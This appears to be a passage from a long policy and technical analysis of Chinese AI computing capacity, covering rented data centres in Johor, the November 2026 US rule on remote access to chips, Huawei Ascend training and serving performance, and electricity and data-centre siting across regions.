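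Export rules on chips don't apply to buildings, so companies with Chinese roots can own data centres abroad. DayOne, a spin-off of the Chinese data-centre company GDS, and Bridge, the foreign arm of China's Chindata, both build in Johor, Malaysia, according to Huxiu's *柔佛数据中心在运容量亚太第一，承接新加坡溢出需求* (2026).

### Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and has since allowed only limited new capacity. The Malaysian state of Johor is less than a kilometre away at the narrowest point of the strait. Its electricity costs about half as much as Singapore's, and its land costs a twentieth as much or less. By mid-2026 its data centres of all kinds had 1,110 megawatts of IT power in operation, 24% more than six months earlier, and only 0.7% was vacant. Huxiu reports that builders with Chinese backgrounds assemble much of a data centre in factories and so finish it in 8 to 12 months,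 compared with 24 to 36 months for Western builders.

The largest AI site in the state is DayOne's Nusajaya campus. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates its growth from satellite and drone images, the cooling equipment and the company's own statements:

| Date | H100e | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 34,000 | 50 |
| January 2026 | 282,000 | 240 |
| October 2026 | 584,000 | 473 |

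The October figure is partly a forecast. The last four buildings looked mostly complete in April, and Epoch AI assumed they would take three months to finish and three more to reach full capacity. If they are running, Nusajaya has three quarters of the computing capacity of the fifth-largest American site, and nearly twice the 320,000 H100e that a frontier training run requires. The whole campus could perform 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, calculated by the method in the first section, which is over three times as many as Grok 4's training run used.

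Epoch AI lists the owner of Nusajaya's chips as unknown and doesn't name any users. The campus therefore shows how much capacity is available in Johor, but not how much of it Chinese companies rent.

ByteDance is the best-documented Chinese customer in Malaysia. It rents chips from Oracle in Johor and has a separate project with Aolani Cloud. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that ByteDance and Aolani planned to deploy about 500 Nvidia systems with a total of 36,000 B200 chips, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. At 2.5 H100e per chip, these equal 90,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of what a frontier training run requires.

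| User | Partner | Location | Known size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Oracle | Johor | not public |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | 90,000 H100e (planned) |
| Alibaba | Speedmatrix, YTL | Johor | not public |
| Unknown | DayOne (site operator) | Nusajaya, Johor | 584,000 H100e |

The rows may overlap, because a cloud company's chips could be in one of DayOne's buildings. ByteDance's total in Johor could therefore be anywhere from under 100,000 to several hundred thousand H100e.

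### What drives ChinaTalk's estimate

ChinaTalk estimated rentals with a simulation like the one it used for smuggling, giving each known or suspected cluster a range of possible sizes. The results run from 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e.

The cluster that ByteDance rents from Oracle in Johor affects the simulation's result more than any other input. The simulation also includes Tencent and Alibaba projects across Southeast Asia, and data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, with ranges based on tender documents and press reports. The input for INF Tech, a Chinese AI company, is firmer than most because its number of chips is public. The simulation then multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered rentals.

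That multiplier is a guess, like the assumed share of smuggling that investigators have found. ChinaTalk is least sure about smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It has heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking these companies for capacity but doesn't know how many of the companies agreed.

The estimate may also be out of date, because ChinaTalk made it early in 2026 and Epoch AI dates about 94% of Nusajaya's capacity to that year. If Chinese companies rent most of the new buildings, they could now have well over a million H100e abroad.

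### Whether distance prevents training

ChinaTalk adds that Chinese companies probably can't use this capacity for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over a distance. A reader replied that distance to the data centre shouldn't prevent training, and that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

Engineers in Beijing can train models in Johor with little trouble from the distance. Training needs fast links between the chips, and if the whole run stays in Johor, those links are no more than a few hundred metres long at most sites. A signal from Beijing takes about 25 milliseconds to arrive, which hardly matters to someone who starts a job and checks its progress.

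Moving training data to a data centre abroad is manageable. A training set of 20 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, takes up 80 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry it to Malaysia in 18 hours. Sending back a finished model with a trillion one-byte weights would take 13 minutes.

ChinaTalk's remark does apply to the million H100e as a whole. They are spread over many sites on several continents, so a single training run can't easily use them all. For training, the size of the largest cluster one company can rent therefore matters more than the total. Scattered chips can still do much of a lab's other work.

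Chinese data law probably restricts some uses of foreign data centres much more than others. Developers first train models on public text and code, most of which they can copy to Malaysia without exporting anyone's personal data. Training on Chinese users' conversations there, or serving those users from there, would send their data out of China. Foreign data centres are therefore best suited to first-stage training and to serving customers outside China, of whom ByteDance has many through TikTok.

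### The rule of November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the official text of the new US rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export agency, released it on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later.

The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip when the seller knows that the chip will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China and Hong Kong. Under US export law, a seller who is aware of a high probability that the chip will go to such a data centre counts as knowing it. The rule does not treat renting out the computing power as an export.

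"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance at one data centre or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores 15,832 by that measure, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s,

or about four of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks. ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani would exceed it more than a hundredfold.

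| Situation | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| New chips for a data centre that will serve Chinese companies above the limit | A licence before shipment |
| A data centre that starts serving them above the limit later | A licence, even if someone else imported the chips |
| A data centre already doing so before 19 November | A licence within 90 days (by 17 February 2027) |
| Any advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A licence, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter files reports |
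| Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media | No licence for remote access |

Data centres, chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect owners in the covered countries. The exemption for American companies applies only to the licence requirement for the five named countries. Oracle could bring chips into Malaysia for its own cloud without a licence, but it would need one to serve ByteDance above the limit.

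The Commerce Department will consider applications case by case, with no stated presumption of refusal. The rule therefore gives the US government control over the rentals, and how many end will depend on its decisions. The department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and can still revise the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen that happen before, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). The department that has to enforce the rule and decide on the licences therefore did not draft it.

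### What escapes the rule

The exemption for recommender systems is probably the largest gap. ByteDance's main business depends on choosing videos for users, which takes many AI chips. It can keep renting chips for that purpose, but the same chips can also train or run a language model. An operator that sees only how busy the machines are may not be able to tell which task they are doing.

The US government also has limited power over chips that are already abroad. A data centre that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. That is a serious threat to an operator that wants to buy newer chips, but much less serious to one that plans to earn what it can from the chips it has. Morrison Foerster also calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so operators may challenge them.

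The rule appears not to cover chips inside the United States, because a sale from Nvidia to an American data centre is not an export. ChinaTalk's estimate includes some rentals there. Chinese companies can also stay below the limit by renting a few hundred chips at each of many unlinked sites. To replace a million H100e that way, they would need about 1,350 sites, and none would be large enough to train a frontier model.

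A company that moves its headquarters out of China and has no Chinese parent might also avoid the rule. Investigating indirect owners should catch simple front companies, but C4ADS had difficulty tracing who is behind Megaspeed, which suggests that determined owners can hide.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has not estimated how much computing the rule affects. ChinaTalk's figure of one million H100e is a rough guide. Gaps in the rule reduce the affected amount, and growth in Johor since the start of 2026 increases it. Even half a million H100e would be more than half of Huawei's expected output for the year. Nvidia's halt of H200 shipments to China became public the day after the rule did, so Chinese labs may lose two sources of foreign chips at once.

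### Reactions

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the rule came out, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

Malaysia has chosen to cooperate with US rules on AI chips. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centres should comply with them (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Six days later the country was advising operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Megaspeed (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). Malaysia has good reason to cooperate, because the US government says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion of the rules, or make it harder for them to buy chips.

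Compliance could be expensive for Malaysia. According to Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026), the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, but investors and lenders are now reassessing the risks. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) describes projects that depend on Chinese demand as the most exposed, and says the industry already faced doubts about its financing and returns. American customers could take over some of the space, since US labs are short of computing capacity and American customers don't need a licence to bring chips into Malaysia.

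Cloud companies first need to work out which customers they can keep. Morrison Foerster suggests that those with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest, so that the government doesn't count the two groups as linked. It also expects the limit and the method of adding up linked sites to be important subjects for industry comments.

### Proposals for customer checks

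The rule requires companies to know their customers, but it doesn't create a general record of who rents how much computing capacity. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. ChinaTalk recommends that the government adopt that proposal and make Nvidia disclose who uses its chips at non-American cloud companies in Southeast Asia. It also supports mandatory reporting of Chinese customers, possibly through the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to remote access.

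Such records would make the new rule much easier to enforce. An operator in Johor knows how many chips it rents to ByteDance but not how many ByteDance rents elsewhere, and the government can't add up the total unless every operator reports. However, governments would also learn a lot about cloud companies' customers, most of whom have nothing to do with China. ChinaTalk acknowledges this privacy problem but leaves it to lawyers and policymakers to solve. Voluntary disclosure seems unlikely to be enough, since ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies how much of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

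## Training and serving models on Chinese hardware

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, now serves its V4.1 Flash model to large numbers of users on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. The delivery company Meituan has trained a model with 1.6 trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. But China's strongest labs still appear to keep Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's, and Huawei's networks and software make it harder to use the chips' full speed.

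### How much of a chip's speed reaches the model

Developers measure how much of a chip's peak speed they actually use with model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as

MFU = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ peak operations per second.

Training takes about six operations per token for each weight the model uses, so a model that uses 48 billion weights for each token needs about 288 billion operations per token. An Ascend 910C has a 16-bit peak of 752 trillion operations a second, so one that processes 800 tokens a second has a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 31%. The guide recommends aiming for an MFU above 40% and looking for faults if it is below 30%.

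There are few published figures for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei reported 30% for its Pangu Ultra model, according to Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (2026). The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training (further training of a finished model) for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For comparison, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure for Nvidia's B300.

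| Training job | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | about 6,000 Ascends | 30% |
| V4-Pro post-training, before tuning | Ascend 910C | 12% |
| V4-Pro post-training, after tuning | Ascend 910C | 34% |
| Beam pre-training | Nvidia B300 | 21% |

These percentages are shares of very different peak speeds. At 34%, a 910C does about 260 trillion useful operations a second, while a B300 at 21% does about 470 trillion. Beam's utilisation is also low by the guide's standard, so a better-tuned Beam run would widen the gap.

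The Shenzhen engineers nearly tripled their utilisation by rewriting software. Attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier text, took about a quarter of the computing time, but the chips' arithmetic units were mostly idle during this step while data moved. The engineers merged long chains of tiny operations, split the model across fewer chips at a time and had an AI agent rewrite the slowest programs. One merged chain ran almost nine times as fast as before. The group used at least 1,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Larger clusters spend more time on communication between chips, so a pre-training run on tens of thousands of chips may not reach 34% utilisation.

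Reliability matters too, because one failed machine can stop a whole training run. Huawei says it cut daily training failures by 70%, but doesn't give the starting level. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that engineers cut the daily failure rate on a cluster of thousands of GPUs from 2% to 0.1%. If those rates apply to machines with eight chips each, a 50,000-chip cluster would have 125 failures a day at the higher rate and about six at the lower one. If each failure stopped training for ten minutes, the cluster would lose about 21 hours of training a day in the first case and about one hour in the second.

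### Nvidia's racks and Huawei's SuperPoDs

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them on its fastest network. Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei is most competitive with Nvidia. Each total below is the number of chips multiplied by the specification of a single chip.

| | Nvidia NVL72 (B300) | CloudMatrix 384 (910C) | Atlas 950 SuperPoD (950DT) |
|---|---|---|---|
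| Chips | 72 | 384 | 8,192 |
| Link speed per chip (TB/s) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Full speed between any two chips | yes | yes | no |
| H100e | 180 | 310 | 4,100 |
| Total memory (TB) | 21 | 49 | 1,180 |

In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at the same time, whichever chips they send it to. Data leaving the rack travels at 0.1 TB/s per chip, a ninth of the speed inside, so software has to keep the heaviest traffic within the rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix extends full-speed links to 384 chips in 16 racks, with copper cables inside each rack and optical ones between racks.

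Huawei cannot build such a network for 8,192 chips. The SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the whole system. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, while data for a distant chip passes through several shared links that may be congested. A chip can send data into the network at 1.0 TB/s, but a distant chip may receive it much more slowly. Huawei hasn't published the speeds between distant chips, so the SuperPoD is hard to judge.

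### A mixture-of-experts example

Most large Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, which splits much of each layer into small networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and 896 experts. Each token goes to 16 experts and uses about 104 billion weights.

When a system serves many users at once, nearly every expert has some token to process. Each chip must then read all the weights it holds to produce the next token for everyone. If operators spread K3's weights evenly, at one byte each, the minimum reading times are:

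| System | Weights per chip | Time to read them |
|---|---|---|
| 72 Ascend 910Cs | 39 GB | 12 milliseconds |
| 384 Ascend 910Cs | 7.3 GB | 2.3 milliseconds |
| 72 Nvidia B300s | 39 GB | 4.9 milliseconds |

By this measure, 384 Ascend chips outperform Nvidia's rack, but that is more than five times as many chips as the rack uses. Each Ascend chip is weaker, which matters less when it has less data to read.

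However, the chips must send tokens to the experts and collect the results in every layer, so a model with 60 layers would need 120 exchanges per token. The messages are tiny, so latency matters more than bandwidth. If each exchange took 22 microseconds longer on the larger network, the CloudMatrix would lose its whole advantage over Nvidia's rack. Spreading K3 across all 8,192 chips of a SuperPoD would save little more time on memory reads and require more exchanges between distant chips. An operator would do better to run about 20 copies of the model, each on neighbouring chips.

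Before tuning, communication took 52% of the chips' time in the V4-Pro training job. Exchanges between experts took less than 8%, which suggests that the CloudMatrix network handled them well. Combining partial results and weight updates took 25%, and passing work from one group of layers to the next took 19%. A larger network doesn't remove those delays, and they can grow with the number of chips.

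### CANN

Developers program Huawei's chips through CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. CANN contains ready-made programs (kernels) for common operations such as matrix multiplication, a compiler that arranges them into a model, and tools for communication between chips. Most developers write their models in PyTorch, a general framework, and an adapter passes the work to CANN. If CANN has no fast kernel for an operation, the model runs slowly or crashes until someone writes one.

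Huawei released CANN more than a decade after Nvidia released CUDA. Developers often called CANN unstable and poorly documented, and Huawei sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them convert their code. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, over 90% were trained on Western chips.

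Small teams still have trouble running models on Chinese hardware. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two models based on DeepSeek's V4-Flash on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. Both worked only after twelve changes to the serving software. One fault had silently corrupted a model's output. Memory errors kept stopping the service under load, so a separate program checked it every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. One model's total output peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests and fell when more arrived. Yu tested one machine with one version of the software, and chose models that use the software's least mature features.

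Analysts disagree about how mature CANN is. Epoch AI thinks it is still years behind CUDA. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) call Huawei's software ecosystem mature and expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. As evidence, they cite DeepSeek's 30 September release of Ascend versions of its tools for writing kernels, multiplying matrices and exchanging data between a model's experts.

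Both views may be right for different users. DeepSeek can rewrite whatever CANN does badly, while a university group has to wait for someone else to fix it. DeepSeek's published code shortens that wait, and Huawei learns what to improve from each new model that runs on Ascend. TrendForce reports that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips both supported DeepSeek V4 on the day of its release, whereas support on chips other than Nvidia's used to lag by months.

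### DeepSeek's R2 and V4

Companies often say that a model "runs on" or "was trained with" Chinese chips, which can mean very different things.

| Model | Work on Chinese chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R2 | failed attempt at training | second-hand report |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | part of training, stage unknown | Huawei's statement |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | post-training by an outside team | technical paper |
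| LongCat-2.0 | all training, and serving | Meituan's statements |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | serving | DeepSeek's operating data and code |

According to a report relayed by Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. This is consistent with what other developers said about CANN at the time, but it is unclear from the report whether the chips, the network or the software failed. In July 2025, however, Blablová and Rahman mentioned unconfirmed rumours that DeepSeek had trained R2 on Ascend.

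DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, in a large version (Pro) and a smaller one (Flash). Huawei said its chips were used for part of Flash's training, according to a Reuters report cited in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Cunningham points out that Huawei didn't say which stage. DeepSeek's paper on V4 describes a method of spreading experts across chips, tested on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, but doesn't name the pre-training hardware, as Zero Future Tech's *DeepSeek V4* notes. According to the newsletter, it was almost certainly Nvidia's.

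The production dates also suggest that DeepSeek pre-trained the model on Nvidia chips. Huawei began mass production of the Ascend 950PR only in early 2026, too late for the pre-training of a model released in April. If DeepSeek had used Ascends for pre-training, they would have been older 910-series chips.

According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors privately in July 2026 that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Cunningham estimates that these chips could process 11–17 trillion tokens a day if they served mostly V4-Flash, or 3–5 trillion with V4-Pro. DeepSeek's demand, excluding its free chat service, is perhaps 3–10 trillion tokens a day. The allocation could therefore serve most of its paid traffic, or generate a large share of the attempts used in reinforcement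 learning.

Running at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed, 16,000 Ascend 950s could complete a pre-training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 48 days without interruptions. If DeepSeek pre-trains its next model on Nvidia chips, a shortage of Ascends is unlikely to be the only reason.

### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

LongCat-2.0 is the strongest evidence that Chinese chips can handle pre-training at scale. Meituan released it in mid-2026 and said it had trained the model from scratch on 50,000 domestic chips, as The Standard's *Chinas Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reports. Its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, gives about 48 billion active weights per token and more than 35 trillion training tokens. The run therefore took about

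6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations,

or a fiftieth of Grok 4's.

Meituan doesn't name the chip, and China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half* lists this as the first of several reasons for caution. Cunningham narrows down the options using Meituan's remark that the chips had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 GB. That rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 and suggests the older 910B, which has 64 GB, or something similar. Assuming 30% utilisation and some lost time, Cunningham estimates that the run took 33 days.

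That estimate implies about 40 million accelerator-hours, while the model card says only "millions". If the total were below ten million, each chip would have had to do at least 280 trillion useful operations a second, about three quarters of a 910B's peak. The Ascend runs with published figures reached less than half that utilisation. Either Meituan used "millions" to mean tens of millions, or its chips were faster than the 910B.

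Meituan designed the model and the cluster around weak chips with little memory. It divided the work in six ways and grouped the chips into superpods of up to 48 machines, which it says raised throughput by 30%. Engineers completed the run without having to return to an earlier saved version of the model. This shows that a Chinese cluster can stay stable through a long run, but Meituan hasn't disclosed the utilisation, the failure rate or how long the run took.

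The model is good but not among the best. Meituan says it matches or beats some versions of Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus on certain coding and agent tests. Outside benchmarks cited by Cunningham place it near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

### Serving V4.1 Flash

The evidence on serving is more detailed. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives DeepSeek's figures from live operation on the Ascend 950DT:

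| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average prompt | 98,440 tokens |
| Share of the prompt already in storage | 97.2% |
| Median wait for the first token | 0.28 seconds |
| Output speed for one user | 138 tokens per second |
| Prompt tokens per chip per second, excluding stored ones | 26,030 |
| Prompt tokens per chip per second, including stored ones | 929,600 |

The last figure is so high because DeepSeek counts tokens that the chip does not have to process. An agent resends its whole history at each step, but DeepSeek keeps the intermediate results from the previous step. Only 2.8% of the prompt is new, and dividing 26,030 by 0.028 gives the higher figure. An average prompt therefore contains about 2,750 new tokens, which one chip can process in about a tenth of a second, consistent with the short wait.

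These are good results for a commercial service. At off-peak prices, a fully loaded chip brings in about 118 yuan (roughly $17) an hour, so it could earn back its assumed price of $20,000 in about seven weeks. DeepSeek says the chips handle a large volume of V4.1 Flash traffic, but it hasn't said how many it uses or what share of users they serve. DeepSeek designed the model and wrote the software itself, so another company would probably get less out of the same hardware.

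### How many Ascends replace one Nvidia chip

Liang's ratio of four to one is reasonable for serving but too favourable to Huawei for training. Cunningham compares the Ascend 950DT with the GB300, Nvidia's B300 chip in its rack system:

| Measure | Ascend 950DTs per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory size and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Serving | 3–5 |
| Training | 8–10 |

The training ratio is a modelled estimate that depends on utilisation. The GB300 has about five times the 950DT's peak speed, so a ratio of eight to ten requires Nvidia users to achieve much higher utilisation than Huawei users. They don't always do so, as the 21% reported for Beam shows. Cunningham estimates that in serving, the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300 and a third as much as the 910C.

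Cunningham estimates that about 27,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a training run the size of Kimi K3's in 90 days. On the same assumptions, a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 560,000. Huawei will probably make about 320,000 in 2026, including chips made with smuggled memory. Chinese hardware can therefore support the training runs that Chinese labs do now, but not yet runs on the American scale.

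### Why Chinese models are only months behind

According to DeepSeek's own paper, V4-Pro beat all other open models in April 2026 and trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 only in some areas. The small gap is surprising because OpenAI alone had nearly as much computing capacity at the end of 2025 as all of mainland China.

Efficient design accounts for part of this. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to pre-train, if Moonshot used as much text as Meituan did. That is a twentieth of Grok 4's total. At the speed assumed in the first section, 7,700 H100e could pre-train Kimi K3 in 90 days. The minimum used so far, 320,000 H100e, is what a lab needs to match the largest American runs. A lab that accepts being some months behind can pre-train a model with far fewer.

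Efficiency can't be the whole explanation, though, because Chinese labs publish many of their methods and American labs can use them too. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold every year. A lab with a twentieth of the computing would then trail by 2.7 years. Chinese labs trail by much less than that, probably in part because they are following other labs and can see which approaches work before spending their own computing on them.

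A lab can also follow the leading labs through distillation, in which it sends questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. American labs have accused Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, 35 trillion tokens for pre-training would cost $350 million and be hard to hide, but 10 billion tokens for post-training would cost only $100,000.

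Small amounts of generated data can greatly improve a particular skill. The Shenzhen team trained V4-Flash on 10,000 examples that the model had helped to produce. Its score on a test of formulating optimisation problems rose from 34% to 47%, and to 49% after the team cleaned the data. With 50,000 uncleaned examples it reached only 46%. Training on answers from a stronger model, known as distillation, might help more, so it is a plausible explanation for strong post-training results. But nobody outside the labs knows how much it contributes, and it can't put a lab ahead of the model it copies.

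Foreign chips probably matter most for pre-training. Cunningham reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important runs, and ByteDance and Tencent have said they would use Huawei's chips for serving and Nvidia's for training. A run like K3's uses 7,700 H100e, about 0.3% of the 2.8 million H100e that Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025. Even a lab with a small share of the legally bought, smuggled or rented Nvidia chips has enough for such a run.

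The most likely explanation is that efficient designs keep the training runs small, foreign chips make them practical, and distillation helps with the later stages of training. LongCat-2.0, which Meituan trained without foreign chips, is weaker than the best Chinese models, but Meituan also has less experience than DeepSeek or Moonshot.

### Where the shortage shows

The chip shortage is most visible in serving. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that when DeepSeek previewed V4, it warned that throughput would be a problem until Ascend 950PR systems shipped in quantity in the second half of the year.

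DeepSeek also relies heavily on its smaller model. V4-Flash handles an estimated 70% of its agent traffic, and by Cunningham's figures the same chips can process about 3.5 times as many tokens with Flash as with Pro. At the end of July, DeepSeek released an improved Flash before the final version of Pro. Its off-peak prices encourage customers to move work to quieter hours, but they are a weaker sign of a chip shortage because companies with plenty of chips may offer them too.

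Chinese labs also work hard to get more from each chip. In mid-2026, DeepSeek and another lab, StepFun, published within days of each other software that speeds up text generation. China AI Dispatch interprets this as a sign that computing power is the main constraint on both labs.

The effect on research is harder to see, because labs rarely announce experiments they couldn't run. If the R2 story is right, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Chinese chips and failed. Cunningham estimates that a final pre-training run may use a fifth or less of the computing that goes into developing a model. On domestic hardware, a project like K3 would occupy 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year. At the upper end, three such projects would need nearly all the 950DTs that Huawei makes in 2026, leaving hardly any for serving users.

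## Electricity and data centre sites in the three regions

China has enough electricity for far more AI chips than it can make or import. EU companies can buy Nvidia's chips, but a new site in Europe's main data centre markets may wait years for a grid connection. In the United Arab Emirates, builders finished the first 200 megawatts of the Stargate UAE site in December 2026, but the site has not opened yet.

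### From the power station to the chip

A large data centre needs power stations with spare output, lines that can carry it, and a substation, where transformers lower the voltage to a level the buildings can use. Before granting a connection, the grid operator checks whether its lines could carry the extra load at the busiest hour. If they couldn't, the developer has to wait for new lines, which need their own permits. On site, batteries and diesel generators cover power cuts, and chillers or cooling towers remove the heat.

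A developer can shorten the wait by generating its own electricity. Epoch AI notes that SpaceXAI installed gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. The first 239 megawatts were running about eight months after land clearing began.

Cooling accounts for most of the gap between IT power and facility power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* assumes facility power is 1.2 times IT power at sites run by companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times elsewhere. A site with 200 megawatts of IT power would need 240 or 280 megawatts from the grid.

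Cooling equipment is also the main clue to a site's size when the owner discloses nothing, because the fans are visible in satellite images. At Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, snow lay in some of the fan openings in December 2025, which suggested that those chillers were switched off. About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 170 megawatts could easily be using 120 or 240.

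### Supply and price

China has about 3,400 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly two and a half times as much as the United States, and added 370 gigawatts in 2024 alone, according to *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026). Most of the new capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their rated output. Even at a fifth of rated output, one year's additions would supply an average of 74 gigawatts, more than twice the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the start of 2026. Goldman Sachs forecasts that China will have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, according to Particle.news' *Cheap Power From China’s Expanding Grid Recasts the AI Race*. Europe 2031 forecasts a combined 370 gigawatts for all the world's AI data centres in 2031.

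Electricity prices vary as much within regions as between them. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) gives 0.30–0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour for Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, and Huxiu puts the price in eastern China above 0.6 yuan. Businesses in the EU pay from 8 cents in Finland to 25 cents in Cyprus, according to Silicon Continent's *Should everyone get an AI industry?*. The last column of the table below is a judgement based on evidence about individual sites.

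| Place | Electricity price per kWh | Slowest step for a new AI site |
|---|---|---|
| Western Inner Mongolia | 4–5 cents | obtaining chips |
| Eastern China | over 8 cents | obtaining chips |
| Northern Norway | 4–5 cents | construction |
| EU, main markets | 8–25 cents (whole EU) | grid connection |
| UAE | depends on state utilities | construction and US licences |

Cheap electricity is a limited advantage because the chips cost so much more than the power. Epoch AI's site estimates imply that building and equipping a data centre costs about $38 million per megawatt of IT power. With typical use and 30% overhead, that megawatt consumes about 8,000 megawatt-hours a year, which costs around $350,000 at 4.4 cents per kilowatt-hour and $800,000 at 10 cents. The difference of $450,000 a year is just over 1% of the initial investment, and a developer can afford it more easily than a year's delay.

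In an industry survey cited by the bank MUFG, 67% of European data centre operators named access to power among their biggest challenges for the next three years, while 30% named high energy prices.

### How long sites take

*The Mirror Scarcity* contrasts an eight-year wait for a grid connection in the United States with China, where a large company could in principle build a 100-megawatt training campus in Ulanqab within a year. The Chinese sites Epoch AI has followed by satellite took more than a year, and Colossus 2 in the United States took much less than eight years.

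| Site | Work began | First capacity in use | Months | IT power at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 | 239 MW |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 | 85 MW |
| CoreWeave, Norway | by January 2024 | July 2025 | about 18 | 42 MW |
| Huawei Horinger, China | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 | 42 MW |
| Stargate UAE | June 2025 | not yet (December 2026) | over 18 | 200 MW planned |

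The comparison is a little unfair, because SpaceXAI started with an existing building and its own turbines. The table also leaves out any years a developer spent waiting for permission to start, which is probably where China has its advantage.

Something other than the grid seems to have caused delays at Horinger. One building was structurally complete in February 2025 except for some cooling towers, but didn't start operating until May 2026. Workers were still adding cooling equipment in spring 2026, and Huawei may have had no reason to hurry if it was short of chips.

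### China's move west

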